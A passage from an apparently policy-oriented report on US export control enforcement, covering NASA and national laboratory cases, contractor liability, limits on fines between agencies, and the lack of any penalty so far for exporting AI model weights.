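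Investigators spent several years examining allegations that managers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California had given foreign researchers access to ITAR-controlled information, but federal prosecutors did not bring charges. In February 2014, NASA's inspector general reported that several foreign nationals without the required licenses had worked on projects later found to involve such information. A senior manager had twice shared restricted documents with unlicensed foreigners, and one foreign researcher had traveled abroad with a NASA laptop containing controlled data.

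The conduct resembles parts of the *Roth* case, but the inspector general found poor judgment, not intentional misconduct, by Ames civil servants. Scientists and export control staff seriously disagreed about whether the ITAR covered the work, which would have made it hard to prove willfulness. In *Roth*, by contrast, the employer had clearly said that the ITAR applied, and Roth had agreed not to take project data to China.

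Suspicion can go further than the evidence supports, as it did in a separate case involving the Langley Research Center in Virginia. In March 2013, the FBI arrested a Chinese researcher on a flight to Beijing. The researcher had worked at Langley for a NASA contractor, and prosecutors first alleged false statements about the electronic devices in the researcher's luggage. The researcher eventually pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for misusing a NASA computer, and prosecutors accepted that the devices held no classified or export-controlled information.

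NASA responded quickly to pressure from Congress by temporarily taking its public database of technical reports offline and suspending new access to its facilities for citizens of several countries, including China. These measures affected many scientists who had done nothing wrong. If Congress became alarmed about the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department might similarly halt model releases or remove foreign visitors from joint projects.

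The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a broader review in April 2014. It found that NASA let each center's director decide how much authority the export control officer had, and that at seven of the ten centers the officer was at least three levels below the director. NASA also lacked a complete inventory of its export-controlled technology. GAO recommended clearer authority and better oversight, and NASA agreed.

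An Energy Department laboratory could have the same trouble with AI. Researchers may keep dozens of versions of a model on different servers, and export control staff cannot classify versions they do not know about. A central inventory of models, training data and foreign users would be an inexpensive precaution.

### Cases from the national laboratories

Public cases against people at the national laboratories have usually relied on laws other than export controls. Jianyu Huang, a former scientist at Sandia, took a government laptop to China after telling a counterintelligence officer that he did not plan to take government equipment there. In 2014, Huang pleaded guilty to making a false statement and transporting stolen property and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Neither charge required prosecutors to prove that anything on the laptop needed an export license.

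Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos physicist, offered nuclear weapons information to an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. He pleaded guilty to violating the Atomic Energy Act and other laws, and received a five-year prison sentence in 2015.

The Energy Department can fine the contractors that run its laboratories for failing to protect classified information. In 2007, it proposed fining the University of California, which used to operate Los Alamos, $3 million and its successor $300,000. A subcontractor's employee had taken classified material home, where police found it during a drug investigation. This case is probably a better guide than the BIS cases to what would happen if a laboratory lost control of a classified model, because the department can already act without establishing whether anyone exported the weights.

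BIS and DDTC seem never to have publicly penalized a contractor that runs an Energy Department laboratory. This could mean that the laboratories comply well, that they resolve problems privately, or that investigators focus on other organizations. The published cases do not show which of these explanations apply.

### Why contractors and individuals pay

ECRA and the Arms Export Control Act do not clearly authorize one federal department to fine another. Including agencies in the definition of a "person" may subject them to the rules, but courts usually require a more explicit statement from Congress before allowing punitive fines against the federal government. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the department for past pollution violations because Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity. Congress then amended the hazardous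 waste law to allow such fines, but it has not made a similar change to export law.

A fine between departments would also achieve little, because it would only move money from one government account to another.

The contractor has no such immunity. If the company's engineers installed the defense model in London on a Pentagon official's oral instruction, and no exemption applied, DDTC could still penalize the company. The engineers would probably avoid criminal charges if they honestly believed the official could approve the installation.

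Federal contracting rules give the company another reason to insist on written directions. The company generally cannot bill the government for a fine unless the violation resulted from following specific contract terms or a contracting officer's written instructions, in which case the government might pay the fine indirectly. An oral instruction from a program official would not qualify.

Federal employees can face prosecution as individuals. An Energy Department scientist who secretly sold the radar tool to a foreign company would have no better defense than anyone else. But if a supervisor had approved the transfer and a department lawyer had reviewed it, prosecutors would struggle to prove the scientist knew it was illegal.

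For ordinary mistakes, an agency has to police itself:

- **Inspectors general** can investigate, publish their findings and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but they cannot fine or dismiss anyone.
- **Managers** can reprimand, suspend or fire an employee and can ask for a review of the person's security clearance. Privacy rules often keep the result secret.
- **Congress** can hold hearings, ask GAO for an audit or restrict funding. Since 2011, for example, it has used spending laws to limit NASA's cooperation with China.

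These methods work best when someone reports the problem. If an agency never checks whether a transfer needed authorization, a violation may go unrecorded. The exemptions make this more likely, because an agency that relies on Section 126.4 or GOV does not have to file a license application that another department would review.

### No known penalty over model weights

US authorities do not appear to have penalized anyone for exporting model weights in any public enforcement case. Commerce threatened Anthropic with penalties in the June 2026 order but withdrew it without accusing the company of a violation. In the 2024 case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, over files about AI chips and data centers, prosecutors relied on trade secret and economic espionage law.

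The lack of cases is weak evidence that sharing weights is safe. Most weights have needed no license for most destinations, and BIS never enforced the one entry written for them, so there have been few rules to violate. Settlements can also take years. Cadence's illegal sales began in 2015 and became public in 2025, so a case about a transfer in 2026 might not appear until the 2030s.

Even when a case appears, it may leave the main legal questions open. Companies usually settle, so no court rules on whether weights are software, whether they contain their training data, or whether hosted access is an export. A prosecutor would probably avoid those questions too. If a laboratory employee sent a foreign company both a model and the ITAR-controlled reports used to train it, the simplest charge would be for exporting the reports.
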